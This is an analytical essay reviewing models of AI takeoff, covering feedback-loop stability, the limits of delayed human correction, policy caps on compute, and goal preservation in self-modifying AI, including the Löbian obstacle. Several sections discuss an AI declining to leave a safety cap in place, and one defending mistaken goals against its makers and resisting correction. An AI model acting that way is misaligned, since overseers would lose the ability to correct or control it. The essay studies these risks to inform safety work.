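| 6 months | 100 | 11 |
| 9 months | 100 | 12 |
| 30 seconds before 12 months | 100 | 30 |
| 12 months | 10,000 | infinite |
| 24 months | 10^16 | |

The process on the right is the one with a singularity, yet it seems almost stagnant until the last moments of the year. The one on the left never becomes infinite, and it would be far more alarming to live through. (No real process could follow the right-hand column to the end, since its later rounds would have to take less than any physical operation does.)

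Growth can also outpace every exponential when each round of improvement brings only a modest gain and the rounds don't shrink to zero length in a finite time. If the first round takes 6 months, the second 3, the third 2 and the nth 6/n, the total time grows without limit as rounds are added, so ability never becomes infinite. But 3 rounds fit into the first year, 30 into the first two years and 226 into the first three. If each round improves ability by 10%, ability is a third higher after one year, 17 times as high after two and about two billion times as high after three.

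Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the monthly growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points, the measure would increase about 310-fold in the first year and another 260,000-fold in the second, but it would still be finite on every later date. Anyone who assumes the equation dy/dt = y^k would instead conclude that it reaches infinity in a finite time, because all faster-than-exponential growth does so in that equation.

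For the same reason, a shrinking doubling time is poor evidence of a coming singularity. In the left-hand column, the doubling time halves with every round while the generation time stays at six months. Ord therefore suggests it may be worth requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for initial model training and the reinforcement learning that follows.

Ord finds it plausible that growth would move from one exponential to a faster one. At first, human research sets the pace. As AI takes over, the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs. Once the generation time can't fall any further, growth settles at the higher rate, then levels off as ability nears some limit.

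The order in which AI automates the work also matters. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. They expect software, which has the shortest delays, to be automated first, and chip production, which has the longest, to be automated last. The loop likely to start first is therefore the one that More's waiting times would slow least.

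In July 2026, Ord told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an explosion, and that human-level AI could easily be more than a decade away. That forecast is not based on the mathematics in the paper.

### Altman's gentle version

The best-known recent statement of the gradual view, Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), is more confident. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", Altman wrote, but he found it much less strange than one might expect. People who were amazed that AI could write a beautiful paragraph soon wondered when it would write a novel. In the singularity, he wrote, "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". He expects that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. He also expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thinks the world will be getting rich so quickly that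 it can consider policies it could never afford before.

More relied on friction to slow the change, but most of the forces Altman describes speed it up. AI tools help researchers build better AI, which he calls "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". The money that AI earns pays for more data centres, and robots may eventually build other robots and chip factories, which would remove the physical delays More counted on. Altman thinks all this stays livable because people can adapt to almost anything and the change arrives in small steps.

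He adds that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". This is true as long as the doubling time stays the same. If ability doubles every year, the next ten years always bring a thousandfold gain that makes the last ten look trivial, so a steep view ahead doesn't mean that the doubling has sped up. But Altman also considers AI doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month. If that cut the doubling time from a year to a month, the thousandfold gain would take ten months instead of ten years, and the change would feel faster than before.

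His proposed path also requires somebody to solve the alignment problem first, which will not happen by itself. He defines solving it as guaranteeing that AI systems learn and act towards what people collectively want over the long term. Only then should the world focus on making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country.

OpenAI had earlier offered a strategic reason for developing AI soon. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a post by two outsiders who were not fully convinced, reconstructs the reasoning. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can.) The central idea is *compute overhang*, which is computing power that exists but that AI developers aren't yet using. If a large stock builds up, a new method or the end of a ban could put it all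 to work at once, and AI's abilities would jump. Developers who use computing power as it becomes available leave less room for such a jump. Starting early, while there are few leading companies, should also make it easier for them to agree to slow down later.

The next step in the argument is to compare the value of time before and during the takeoff. During it, safety researchers can experiment on powerful systems, governments can regulate products that exist, and the public can get used to them. It may therefore be worth reaching AGI sooner if progress beyond it is then slower. One commenter guessed that a pause in AI development would add six months before the takeoff but shorten the takeoff by three. By that estimate, the pause loses more than it gains only if a month during the takeoff is worth more than two months before it. Another commenter estimated that, for alignment research,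 a month during the takeoff is worth ten months before it. There is little evidence for either estimate, but the case for moving quickly depends on them.

It also depends on whether companies can make the exchange. A third commenter objected that "You can't just choose 'slow takeoff'", arguing that the speed is mostly a property of the technology and that a company's main influence is to make AI arrive sooner. Using up spare computing power may also encourage people to build more of it. Altman's own essay describes AI's commercial success as driving a compounding expansion of data centres. And if a slow takeoff needs companies to coordinate and choose the right moment to start, the change does not stay gradual by itself.

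### Gradual change that isn't gentle

In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through Altman's essay almost line by line and called the present normality the "calm before the storm". He argued that the world won't become strange until superintelligence is built, even if we are close to building it. If so, both Altman and his critics should have expected an uneventful 2025, and it isn't evidence for either side.

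Mowshowitz also thought that Altman misused the history of adaptation. People can't adapt to some changes, such as decapitation, and they can't adapt their way into competing with something far more capable than they are. In the industrial revolution, workers moved to tasks that machines couldn't do. If AI can do the new tasks as well, workers will have no other tasks to move to. His example was chess, where a human working with a program could beat the program alone for a while, until the programs improved so much that the human contributed nothing. Chess players still play one another, so people may keep activities in which being human is the point, but that is a much narrower kind of adaptation than Altman promised.

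He summarised Altman's safety plan as "solve alignment", which names the problem without saying how to solve it. He also saw a conflict between the plan's two parts. If superintelligence is widely available and users have a lot of freedom, it is unclear how all those systems will work towards what people collectively want, or who decides what that is.

People who expect a continuous takeoff don't necessarily find it reassuring. As Astral Codex Ten puts it, the face of Mount Everest is gradual and continuous, but nobody would want to ski down it. Davidson's model predicted about three years between AI that could do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. On that timeline, a student who started a four-year degree when AI could do 20% of jobs would graduate after it could do every job the degree might lead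 to.

Steady growth can still be dangerous if it is very fast, a point Ord also raised. *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane* cites an estimate from the research organisation Forethought that total research capability could grow about fivefold a year. Over ten years it would multiply by about ten million, which Forethought thinks would be enough for more than three centuries of technological development at current rates. Even though the growth rate stays constant in this estimate, a law that took five years to pass would be written for a world about a century and a half out of date.

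Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links delay the large gains from AI but "may actually speed up the risks". AI has to improve nearly every link in the chain to raise output a great deal, but it can do great damage by breaking just one. A system that is superhuman only at software engineering wouldn't transform the economy, but a criminal could use it to attack banks or a virology laboratory. Economic statistics might therefore show a soft takeoff for years while the danger grew quickly.

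### Stability or delay

Friction can also disappear. In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue that societies have always pursued incompatible aims, such as economic growth and environmental protection. Societies survived these contradictions because decisions took time and failures mostly stayed local. The authors argue that AI removes this margin of error by speeding up decisions and tying economic, political and social systems more closely together. On this view, the slow institutions that More expected to restrain superintelligence are among the first things it would change.

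Sornette and colleagues' examples include the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another within milliseconds caused extreme swings in share prices, and the failure of highly optimised supply chains during the COVID-19 pandemic. None of these cases involved a system that improved itself. They were also picked because they went wrong, so they don't show how often fast, closely connected systems fail. But they show how people can lose a safety margin without deciding to give it up. Delay costs money, so companies remove it wherever they can, and often nobody finds out what the delay protected until something breaks.

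Sornette and colleagues recommend deliberately keeping some friction, through compulsory waiting periods and several stages of approval for decisions that are hard to reverse, and through limits on how quickly companies can deploy AI where safety is critical. They point out that finance, aviation and nuclear command already accept such limits despite intense competition. This is sensible advice, but recommending deliberate limits means giving up the claim that the change will stay gradual by itself.

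Whether friction stabilises a takeoff or only delays it depends on how the friction changes as AI improves. Rising research difficulty can damp a takeoff because it increases with ability, and if it increases fast enough, a burst of progress will slow down again. Physical waiting times don't increase with ability, but they don't disappear either, so they set a minimum generation time for any improvement loop that includes them. However, an AI may find a loop that avoids them.

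Most of the frictions that More and Sandberg described are different, because AI can reduce them as it becomes stronger. Shortages of specialists, tasks that only people can do and organisations that take years to change all slow the process while AI is weak. They resemble a resistive term that shrinks as y grows, so they are weakest when the pace is most dangerous. They can still delay the change by years, and that time could be extremely valuable if people use it to prepare.

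The remaining frictions that could keep the pace within bounds without anyone's help are rising difficulty and minimum generation times. Neither is related to how fast a person can learn a new trade or a government can write a law.

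## The view that stability depends on how the feedback loop is built

Some researchers think that a takeoff's stability depends on the strengths and delays in its feedback loop, and that takeoffs are not inherently stable or unstable. Similarly, a microphone near a loudspeaker may howl or stay quiet, depending on the volume. This view supports hopes for a controlled takeoff, because people may be able to change parts of the loop, but it also leads to the most precise argument that control would fail.

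### Gain against difficulty

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models this idea mathematically. In the model, a whole research operation improves, including its AI models, computers, tests and human staff. Its capability, x, is the average logarithm of how much cheaper a fixed set of research tasks has become. A steady rise in x therefore means costs keep falling by the same percentage each year.

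The *recursive gain*, a, is how strongly a small rise in capability would raise the productivity of later AI research if none of the benefit were lost. In practice some is lost, because an AI's idea may fail a test, wait months for computing power or never be used in the next model. The share that remains is χ (chi), so the gain that feeds back into research is g = χa. The *hardening* of the research frontier, σ, counteracts this gain and measures how quickly further progress gets harder as capability rises.

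Suppose that a = 2, χ = 0.75 and σ = 1. When x rises by 0.1, the feedback makes research about 16% more productive and the extra difficulty makes it about 10% less productive. Overall, progress becomes about 5% faster, so the next rise in x comes sooner. Burtsev's threshold is

R = χa/σ = 1

Small disturbances grow when R is above 1, making the loop self-amplifying, and shrink when R is below 1. In the example, 75% of the gain survives the pipeline and R is 1.5. If only 40% survived, R would be 0.8 with the same AI model and research problems.

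This is the same boundary as k = 1 in the equation dy/dt = y^k, because k equals 1 + χa − σ when x is the logarithm of y and there is no delay. Splitting up the exponent shows where a laboratory could intervene.

A laboratory with many human reviewers can have a high χ if they work efficiently, and even a fully automatic one will have a low χ if most of its output is wrong. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that language models that revised their own reasoning without outside feedback often got worse, and that even the most sophisticated programs that rewrite their own code have relied on tests designed by people. Some of these results come from models now several generations old, so they are weak evidence about what current systems can do alone. They do support the narrower point that a loop can stall without a reliable check.

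### Speed and self-amplification

Now suppose that a lucky discovery puts capability slightly ahead of its expected course. If this disturbance grows at a rate λ, then

λ + vσ = vg·e^(−λτ)

where v is the current pace of progress in units of capability per year, and τ is the time before an improvement raises research productivity. (It is close to what Ord calls the generation time.) The term vσ is the damping from rising difficulty. The feedback on the right depends on how large the disturbance was τ years ago, when it was smaller by a factor of e^(−λτ).

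If v = 1, σ = 1 and g = 1.5, then with no delay λ is 0.5 a year and the disturbance doubles in about 1.4 years. With a one-year delay, λ is only about 0.21, because 1 + 0.21 is close to 1.5 × e^(−0.21), and doubling takes about 3.3 years. A longer delay would slow the growth further but never stop it. *Stability region and critical delay* (Nishiguchi, 2021) gives the general result for equations of this kind, that the length of the delay never determines whether the process is stable when the delayed feedback is positive.

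More computing power raises v, which multiplies both the damping and the feedback, so progress speeds up but the balance between the two stays the same. It also cannot overcome the delays from slow training runs and long experiments, which limit how fast the loop can amplify. If v were ten times higher in the example, λ would be 5 a year with no delay but only about 0.37 with a delay of one year. However high v went, λ could not exceed (ln R)/τ, which is about 0.41 here.

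The speed of progress doesn't show whether a loop is self-amplifying. Progress could be fast with R at only 0.8 if a government spent enough to make v very high. A self-amplifying loop can also be slow. If R is 1.05, vσ is 1 and the delay is half a year, a disturbance takes about 21 years to double, and nobody would notice it on a chart of benchmark scores. Burtsev therefore recommends measuring how much each gain in research ability helps to produce the next one.

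Self-amplification can also end. Burtsev simulated a research field in which progress becomes steadily harder as capability x approaches a ceiling at x = 1. The share χ starts at one half and rises as AI improves. Human-level AI arrives at x = 0.5 and far superhuman AI at x = 0.8. The table gives the results for several values of a, with R calculated from the model's formulas.

| Recursive gain, a | R at the start | Highest R | Years to human-level AI | Further years to far superhuman AI |
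|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21 | 53 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 13 | 12 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev set the 24 years from expert surveys and chose the other numbers to show a range of behaviour, so the results are not forecasts. But they do show that R = 1 is a poor dividing line between soft and hard takeoffs. With a = 3, the loop amplifies only slightly, and only while x is between about 0.11 and 0.30, so the amplification ends well before human-level AI. Yet it still helps cut the second stage from 72 years to 12. Even with a = 0.5, where the loop never amplifies, far superhuman AI comes 22 years earlier than it would without feedback.

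The ceiling guarantees that the amplification ends, but Burtsev does not claim that any real ceiling is final. A new kind of model or training method could raise it and start another episode. The amplification can also end too late to help. With a = 15, the loop passes both thresholds within six months of each other before it slows down.

Burtsev also considers a hardware shortage, which would delay what people can run but leave R unchanged. Suppose far superhuman AI needs a hundred times as much computing power as human-level AI, and the supply grows at a rate of 0.25 a year. If the supply is already twice what human-level AI needs when its software arrives, the remaining fiftyfold increase takes almost 16 years. This would stretch the second stage from 12 years to 16 for a = 3, and from five months to 16 years for a = 15, although a more efficient algorithm could shorten the wait by reducing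 the computing power required.

### Two laboratories that would each be stable alone

Research also spreads between organisations. Suppose two similar laboratories each have an R of 0.6 on their own, so an advance in either would fade. Each also benefits from the other's advances, through publications, shared software and staff who change jobs. If this adds 0.5, then when both are slightly ahead of their expected course, the total for each is 1.1 and their leads grow.

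The benefits have to flow both ways. If the second laboratory learned from the first but gave nothing back, an advance would pass from the first to the second only once, its effects would fade, and the pair's R would be 0.6.

The same exchange makes the gap between the laboratories shrink faster. If one is ahead and the other equally far behind, the 0.5 counts against the leader, so R for the gap is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. With vσ = 1 and no delays, their shared lead grows at 0.1 a year while the gap between them closes at 0.9 a year. Without the exchange, both would shrink at 0.4 a year. In this example, the exchange makes the pace unstable but the balance of power more stable, so a policy that improves one can make the other worse.

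Burtsev's simulations with three actors support the same conclusion. In an open network with 20% less research effort than the reference case, the step from human-level to far superhuman AI took 2.8 years. Among closed laboratories that shared little, it took 6.1 years, even though their development cycles were shorter. The laboratories also gradually diverged. As before, the inputs are only illustrative.

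### The same threshold in economic terms

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reach a very similar threshold using *elasticities*. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. They ask whether AI progress would show *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that it would keep accelerating even if outside inputs, such as human labour and the computing power used for training, stopped growing. They distinguish this from an intelligence explosion, which they define as ability becoming infinite at a finite date.

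Suppose AI algorithms become 1% more efficient. Past discoveries help with new ones, but the easy ones are gone, so this alone might raise the rate of discovery by only 0.4%. More efficient algorithms also make AI more capable, say by 0.5%. If each 1% of capability raises the rate of discovery by 1.4%, that adds another 0.7%, for a total of 1.1%. The rate of discovery only has to rise by 1% to keep the same percentage rate of progress, so progress accelerates. If a shortage of experiments cut the 1.4% to 1%, the total would be 0.9% and progress would slow down. In Burtsev's terms, the gain in the first case is 0.7 and the hardening is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

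Cunningham and colleagues argue that a weak link inside AI research could end amplification even without a ceiling on AI as a whole. If training a model involves two equally costly processes and AI can improve only one of them, the total cost can never fall by more than half. The result is a *growth spurt* that stalls unless AI also learns to improve the other process.

More computing power leaves the regime unchanged if the money for it comes from outside the loop. If AI earns the money that pays for the chips, computing power becomes part of the loop and adds to its gain. This can happen in a single company as well as in a whole economy. AI companies already spend their revenue on chips, so speed and self-amplification are cleanly separate only over periods too short for much reinvestment.

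The two papers agree about the threshold because they make similar assumptions, so their agreement is not evidence that real AI research follows the equations. In a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop is below the threshold but getting stronger. In a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

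### When correction comes late

If a loop is self-amplifying, people could try to supply the missing damping. A regulator might cut the computing power available for AI research whenever capability ran ahead of an agreed course, or a laboratory might retrain a model whose goals had drifted. Rising difficulty acts at once, but people first have to notice a deviation, agree on a response and carry it out. Although a delay within a self-amplifying loop slows its growth, a delay in correcting the loop makes the correction less effective.

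The simplest equation for this is

dz/dt = mz(t) − cz(t − τ)

where z is the deviation, m is the rate at which it grows if nobody intervenes, c is the strength of the correction, and τ is now the overseers' delay. They are always responding to the deviation as it was τ years ago. If c is too small, the deviation keeps growing. If c is too large, they go on pushing after the deviation has gone, overshoot, and then overshoot in the other direction by more. People do this in an unfamiliar shower when the water takes a while to respond to the tap.

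In 1950 Hayes found the exact range of feedback strengths that keep the loop stable, and Nishiguchi gives another proof. The strength c must be greater than m but below a limit that falls as the delay gets longer. Once mτ reaches 1, that limit has fallen to m, so no strength works. If a deviation grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every six months, m is 2 per year, which gives these ranges.

| Overseers' delay | Strengths of correction that work, per year |
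|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 to 17.6 |
| 3 months | 2 to 5.1 |
| 5 months | 2 to 2.6 |
| 6 months or more | none |

Overseers who need eight months would therefore fail, however hard they tried. Five months might well be too long too, because the correction would have to be accurate to within about 13%, and m is rarely known exactly.

A legislature that takes five years to respond can stabilise only deviations that take more than about three and a half years to double. A laboratory team that can respond within a week could in principle stabilise a deviation that doubles every five days.

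A strong response can destabilise even a process that would otherwise have stayed where it was. *Delayed Dynamics with Transient Resonating Oscillations* (2022) gives the stability condition for this case, where m is zero, as c < π/(2τ). With a delay τ of eight months, the limit is about 2.4 a year. Stronger correction produces growing swings.

This is the most precise form of the objection to a controlled takeoff. It requires only that deviations grow faster than people can respond, which could happen without an intelligence explosion, malicious AI or careless overseers.

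It also means that speed matters more than R alone suggests. In the example with g = 1.5, σ = 1 and no delay in the improvement loop, m is v × (g − σ). At v = 1, m is 0.5 a year, and overseers have up to two years to respond. At v = 10, R is still 1.5, but m is 5 a year, and they have up to about ten weeks. Extra computing power can therefore make the process too fast for people to correct, even though it leaves the regime unchanged.

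### How far the limit depends on its assumptions

In the equation, overseers respond only to the size of a deviation. A sensible regulator would also look at the trend, and respond more strongly to a deviation that is growing than to one of the same size that is shrinking. With the right settings, this raises the limit on mτ from 1 to 2. The overseers who need eight months have an mτ of about 1.33, so they could succeed after all. But they would have to measure the trend accurately, which is harder than measuring the level.

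With foresight, there is in theory no fixed limit. Overseers who know how fast deviations grow, and remember which corrections are already on the way, can use an old measurement to estimate the present deviation and respond to that estimate. But any error in the measurement grows by a factor of e^(mτ) by the time they act. For mτ = 1.33, the factor is about 3.8, so a 1% error becomes nearly 4%. If deviations grew four times as fast, the factor would be about 200. Foresight therefore removes the fixed limit, but control still gets much harder as mτ rises. It also works worst in a takeoff unlike anything people have seen before.

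The equation also has only one variable, while a takeoff has many. Nishiguchi notes that the mathematics changes when two variables drive each other in cycles, and that in some of these cases a longer delay can stabilize an unstable process, though it would be unwise to rely on this. A more practical problem is that overseers can control the variable they are watching while losing control of another, such as the systems' goals.

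The assumption that seems easiest to change is that the process continues while the overseers deliberate. If a laboratory doesn't let a model work on its successor until reviewers have tested and corrected it, the deviation can't pass to the next generation during the review. Even if the deviation would otherwise triple each generation, it will shrink as long as reviewers remove more than two thirds of it each time, whether the review takes a day or a year. If their corrections always arrive one generation late, simple proportional correction works only when the deviation would otherwise grow by less than 100% per generation. With a delay of two generations, that limit falls to 50%.

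So whether the next generation has to wait for a review matters more than how long the review takes. But waiting slows development, and reviewers still have to be able to find the deviation.

Stein (1989) emphasised to an audience of control engineers in *Respect the Unstable* that some limits remain even without any delay. One is the amount of correction people can apply. If a deviation grows at a rate of twice its current size per year and overseers can remove at most 10 points a year, they will never recover from a deviation of more than 5 points. Correction that works for small errors can therefore fail completely after one large unexpected deviation.

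### What a policy can guarantee

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, ask which policies would prevent a runaway. The policies they consider include capping electrical power, throttling computing jobs, limiting incoming data, and holding a system back until it passes an evaluation.

Suppose a policy keeps the growth rate of capability, I, below some function h(I). The integral of 1/h(I), from the present level to infinity, is the time capability would take to become infinite if it always grew as fast as the policy allowed. Jafari and colleagues prove that if this integral is infinite, capability cannot become infinite in finite time. A limit of h(I) = I is therefore strict enough, since it allows only exponential growth, but h(I) = I² is not.

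But the theorem permits exponential growth at any speed, so a policy that let capability double every day would satisfy it. Jafari and colleagues also state that capability stays bounded if its growth rate has a ceiling, but a quantity growing at a constant rate eventually exceeds any bound. They prove only that a suitable policy would rule out infinite capability, which a minimum generation time would rule out anyway.

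The framework assumes that a suitable policy exists without showing how to design one, and it leaves delays to future work, so it mostly omits the hard part of controlling a takeoff. Its limits on power also depend on a fixed maximum for how much capability a system can gain from each bit it processes, but better algorithms may be able to raise the actual gain per bit for a long time before any such maximum matters.

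Jafari and colleagues' proposals for measurement are more useful. Operators would estimate from their own records whether improvement is growing more than in proportion to capability, and slow down as the margin shrinks. They also give a formula for how many observations this test needs. If the noise in the rate of improvement is as large as the variation in capability (both on logarithmic scales), an operator needs about 600 independent observations to reliably tell an exponent of 1.1 from 1. At one a week, that takes almost twelve years. If the noise is only a fifth as large, 25 observations are enough, or about six months. This time adds to the overseers' delay, so noisy benchmarks can make correction impossible even if everyone is ready to act.

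### Choices that change the loop

Some of the choices open to laboratories and governments change the gain, while others change the damping, the pace or a delay.

| Choice | What it changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Buying more computing power with outside money | Pace | Same R, but less time to correct deviations |
| Buying it with money that AI earns | Gain | Raises R over time |
| Giving AI more of the research to do | Gain | Raises R if the work is good enough to use |
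| Rejecting more AI-made research before use | Gain, through χ | Lowers R |
| Making research tools and results harder to share | Gain between laboratories | Slows joint amplification, but lets gaps in power last longer |
| Setting a fixed cap on power or computing jobs | Pace | Same R, but more time to correct deviations |
| Tightening the cap automatically as capability rises | Damping | Can stop amplification if it acts soon enough |
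| Testing each model before it works on the next | Delay in the improvement loop | Slows amplification and keeps correction from falling behind |
| Agreeing in advance who may stop a project, and when | Delay in correction | Widens the range of corrections that work |

A fixed cap slows everything equally, so disturbances still grow, but more slowly. A cap that tightens as capability rises reduces research effort when capability gets ahead, just as harder problems would. In the example with a gain of 1.5 and a hardening of 1, a rule that acted at once and added 0.6 to the hardening would bring R down to about 0.94. A rule that acted late would be subject to the limit on delayed correction. Either way, the AI would have to leave the cap in place, and whether it did would depend on its goals as well as on the loop.

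Using AI to review AI research could shorten the overseers' delay from months to hours. But the same reviewers would approve good research faster, which raises χ and shortens the improvement loop. Whether this makes the process more stable depends on whether oversight or improvement speeds up more.

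## The view that the right decision architecture preserves goals

Whether an AI would keep a brake on its own progress depends on its goals, which can go wrong even when it improves itself at a comfortable pace. In *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2008) described how goal drift could begin inside a single AI. The AI revises its own code many times, some revisions have side effects it did not foresee, and its top-level goal gradually changes.

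Several researchers hope to keep such errors small through a system's decision architecture, however fast the loop runs.

### How copying errors add up

Suppose each generation of AI keeps 99% of what its makers intended. If nobody repairs the losses, the share left after n generations is 0.99ⁿ, which is 90% after ten generations but only 37% after a hundred. A hundred generations take fifty years at two new models a year, but only a little over three months if an AI redesigns itself every day.

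The result is very different if each generation also shrinks or enlarges the error it inherits. Let e be the total error, measured in points, and suppose each generation adds one new point. If r is the factor by which a generation multiplies inherited error, then

next e = r × e + 1

With r = 0.8, each generation removes a fifth of the old error. The total settles at 5 points, where the fifth removed equals the one point each generation adds. With r = 1.05, each generation makes the old error 5% worse, and the total grows without limit.

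| Generations | Share lost with no repair | Error when r = 0.8 | Error when r = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 4.5 points | 13 points |
| 20 | 18% | 4.9 points | 33 points |
| 50 | 39% | 5.0 points | 209 points |
| 100 | 63% | 5.0 points | 2,610 points |

(An error can exceed 100 points because an AI can do worse than ignore its makers' aims. It can work against them.)

If a fraction r of the existing error carries over to the next generation and r is below 1, the total error settles at s/(1 − r), where s is the new error per generation. A little repair is therefore not enough to keep the error small. With one new point per generation, the total approaches 5 points when r = 0.8 but 100 points when r = 0.99.

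Nobody can really measure goals in points, and the harm an error does may have little to do with its size. An AI that values everything people value except their freedom to refuse its help has made only one omission, but that omission could do great harm. Errors also differ in kind. Read, O'Reilly and Jilk distinguish motivation drift, in which what a system wants changes, from representation drift, in which its concepts change. As an example of representation drift, Yudkowsky pointed out in 1998 that the goal "serve humans" doesn't help if "humans" can come to mean robots. The goal would then be lost even though its wording hadn't changed.

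The arithmetic can't settle which of these cases a real design falls into, and that is what the two sides disagree about.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the best-known reason to expect an AI to preserve its goals. An AI that pursues goals has to judge any proposed change to itself by its current goals. Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books and an arsonist who could alter it to enjoy burning them. The altered agent would be perfectly happy, but the present one would consider the burned books a disaster, so it would go to great lengths to prevent the alteration. By the same reasoning, an AI that cares about books has a strong reason to build a successor that cares about them too.

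Omohundro expected AIs to protect their goals in most cases, but he allowed for a few exceptions. For instance, if other agents can read an AI's goals, the AI may gain by changing them, because a visible desire for revenge can deter attackers.

An AI can also keep its goal but stop doing anything useful. Yampolskiy (2014) discusses *wireheading*, in which a system produces its own reward directly instead of earning it, and borrows Omohundro's comparison to counterfeiting. Money is supposed to measure the value of goods and services, but counterfeiters get it without providing any. Omohundro expected AIs to guard against this too, since an agent that cares about books gains nothing from a false report that the books are safe. This argument is convincing only for an agent that cares about the world and not just about the report.

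The bigger problem is that Omohundro's argument works equally well for the wrong goals. An AI that has slightly misunderstood its makers will defend the misunderstanding, if necessary against the makers. In the arithmetic above, goal protection reduces the new error in each generation but does nothing to the inherited error, and it shuts out the people who might have reduced it. The important date is then when the AI becomes able to resist correction, because whatever goals it has on that day are likely to last. (Nick Bostrom's "track hypothesis" of 1998 relies on the same idea, that the values of the first superintelligences could fix the course of the future.)

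The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, therefore treated reliability as a research problem of its own. Its technical agenda calls for an agent architecture that will reliably pursue some set of objectives, so that designers can at least align it with *some* goal. Omohundro's argument gives such an agent a motive to preserve its goals, but the agent may lack the ability. A person who wants to stay kind may still not know whether a new drug will make them cruel. An AI likewise needs some way to predict what a change to itself will do before making it.

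### Why an agent can't simply trust its own proofs

Mathematical proof is the strictest way to check whether a design preserves an agent's goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), studied agents that take an action only after proving that it meets a chosen standard, such as being safe. They wanted these agents to *tile*, meaning that each could approve a successor built on the same principles.

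Suppose agent A is thinking of building a more capable agent B. Both use the same proof system, T, and B will also act only on proof. A can't check each of B's future actions in advance, because if it could work them all out, it would hardly need B. So it has to reason in general terms:

1. B will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore, every action B takes will be safe.

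The second step fails because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955: if T can prove "if T proves this statement, then it is true", then T can already prove the statement itself. If T could prove that conditional for every statement, it could prove it for 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it could then prove 0 = 1. A system that can prove 0 = 1 can prove anything, including that every action is safe. So a proof system worth trusting can't prove that everything it proves is true, and A can't approve B by this route, even if B is an exact copy of A.

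A could approve a successor, B, with a weaker proof system if A's system contains everything in B's, plus the assumption that whatever B's system proves is true. But B would then need a still weaker system for its own successor. An agent that starts a hundred levels up can approve a chain of at most a hundred successors, each able to prove less than its designer, whereas recursive self-improvement is supposed to make each successor more capable.

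Researchers have since found several ways to avoid the obstacle, each with some drawback. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent only think, while the first agent decides whether to act on the second's conclusions. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the logics of knowledge and belief used in most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy lead to contradictions once an agent can reason about itself. It proposes two replacements that avoid them.

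James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) presents a simpler solution for a toy case. Someone offers a program chocolate, then shows it another program's code and asks whether it accepts that program as its successor. The first program and every later one in the chain should take the chocolate. If the obvious rule is used, and a program accepts a successor only with a proof that every chain starting from that successor will keep taking the chocolate, Löb's theorem prevents it from accepting even a copy of itself.

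Payor changed what the program has to prove before it accepts a successor. The program only has to prove that its successor takes the chocolate and that, whenever the successor accepts another program, a proof of that program's good behaviour will exist at that point. It no longer has to prove in advance that all later programs will behave well. Under this rule, the program accepts a copy of itself. Payor said that the idea was at least 13 years old and called the solution brittle. For example, his program rejects a successor that requires only a proof that a proof exists, although such a successor seems reasonable.

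### Giving up certainty

Agents that don't insist on proof may avoid the obstacle. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers estimators that use arguments they may later withdraw. If such an estimator learns that a good argument for a claim exists, it can raise its confidence in the claim without seeing the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to prevent this kind of self-trust. If the estimator later finds a flaw in the argument, it can revise its estimate.

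More recent research is often about when one reasoner should trust another that it can't fully predict. *Abram Demski*, a page from the research mentoring programme MATS, describes a project that models both human scientific progress and AI progress as *logical inductors* to study when one should trust the other. Logical inductors are idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has settled them.

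*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* examines a 2025 tiling theorem's assumption that an agent knows its future self will choose the best action. If the agent is slightly wrong about this, the error carries over into the result without growing, which is better than the r = 1.05 case. The error shrinks only if the agent learns to predict its own choices better.

The Löbian obstacle may never stop a real AI, since a language model works by statistical prediction and doesn't require a proof before it helps train the next one. However, an agent that required a proof and obtained it would pass on its goals without error, as long as the proof covered the right property. Without that requirement, every step has some chance of error.

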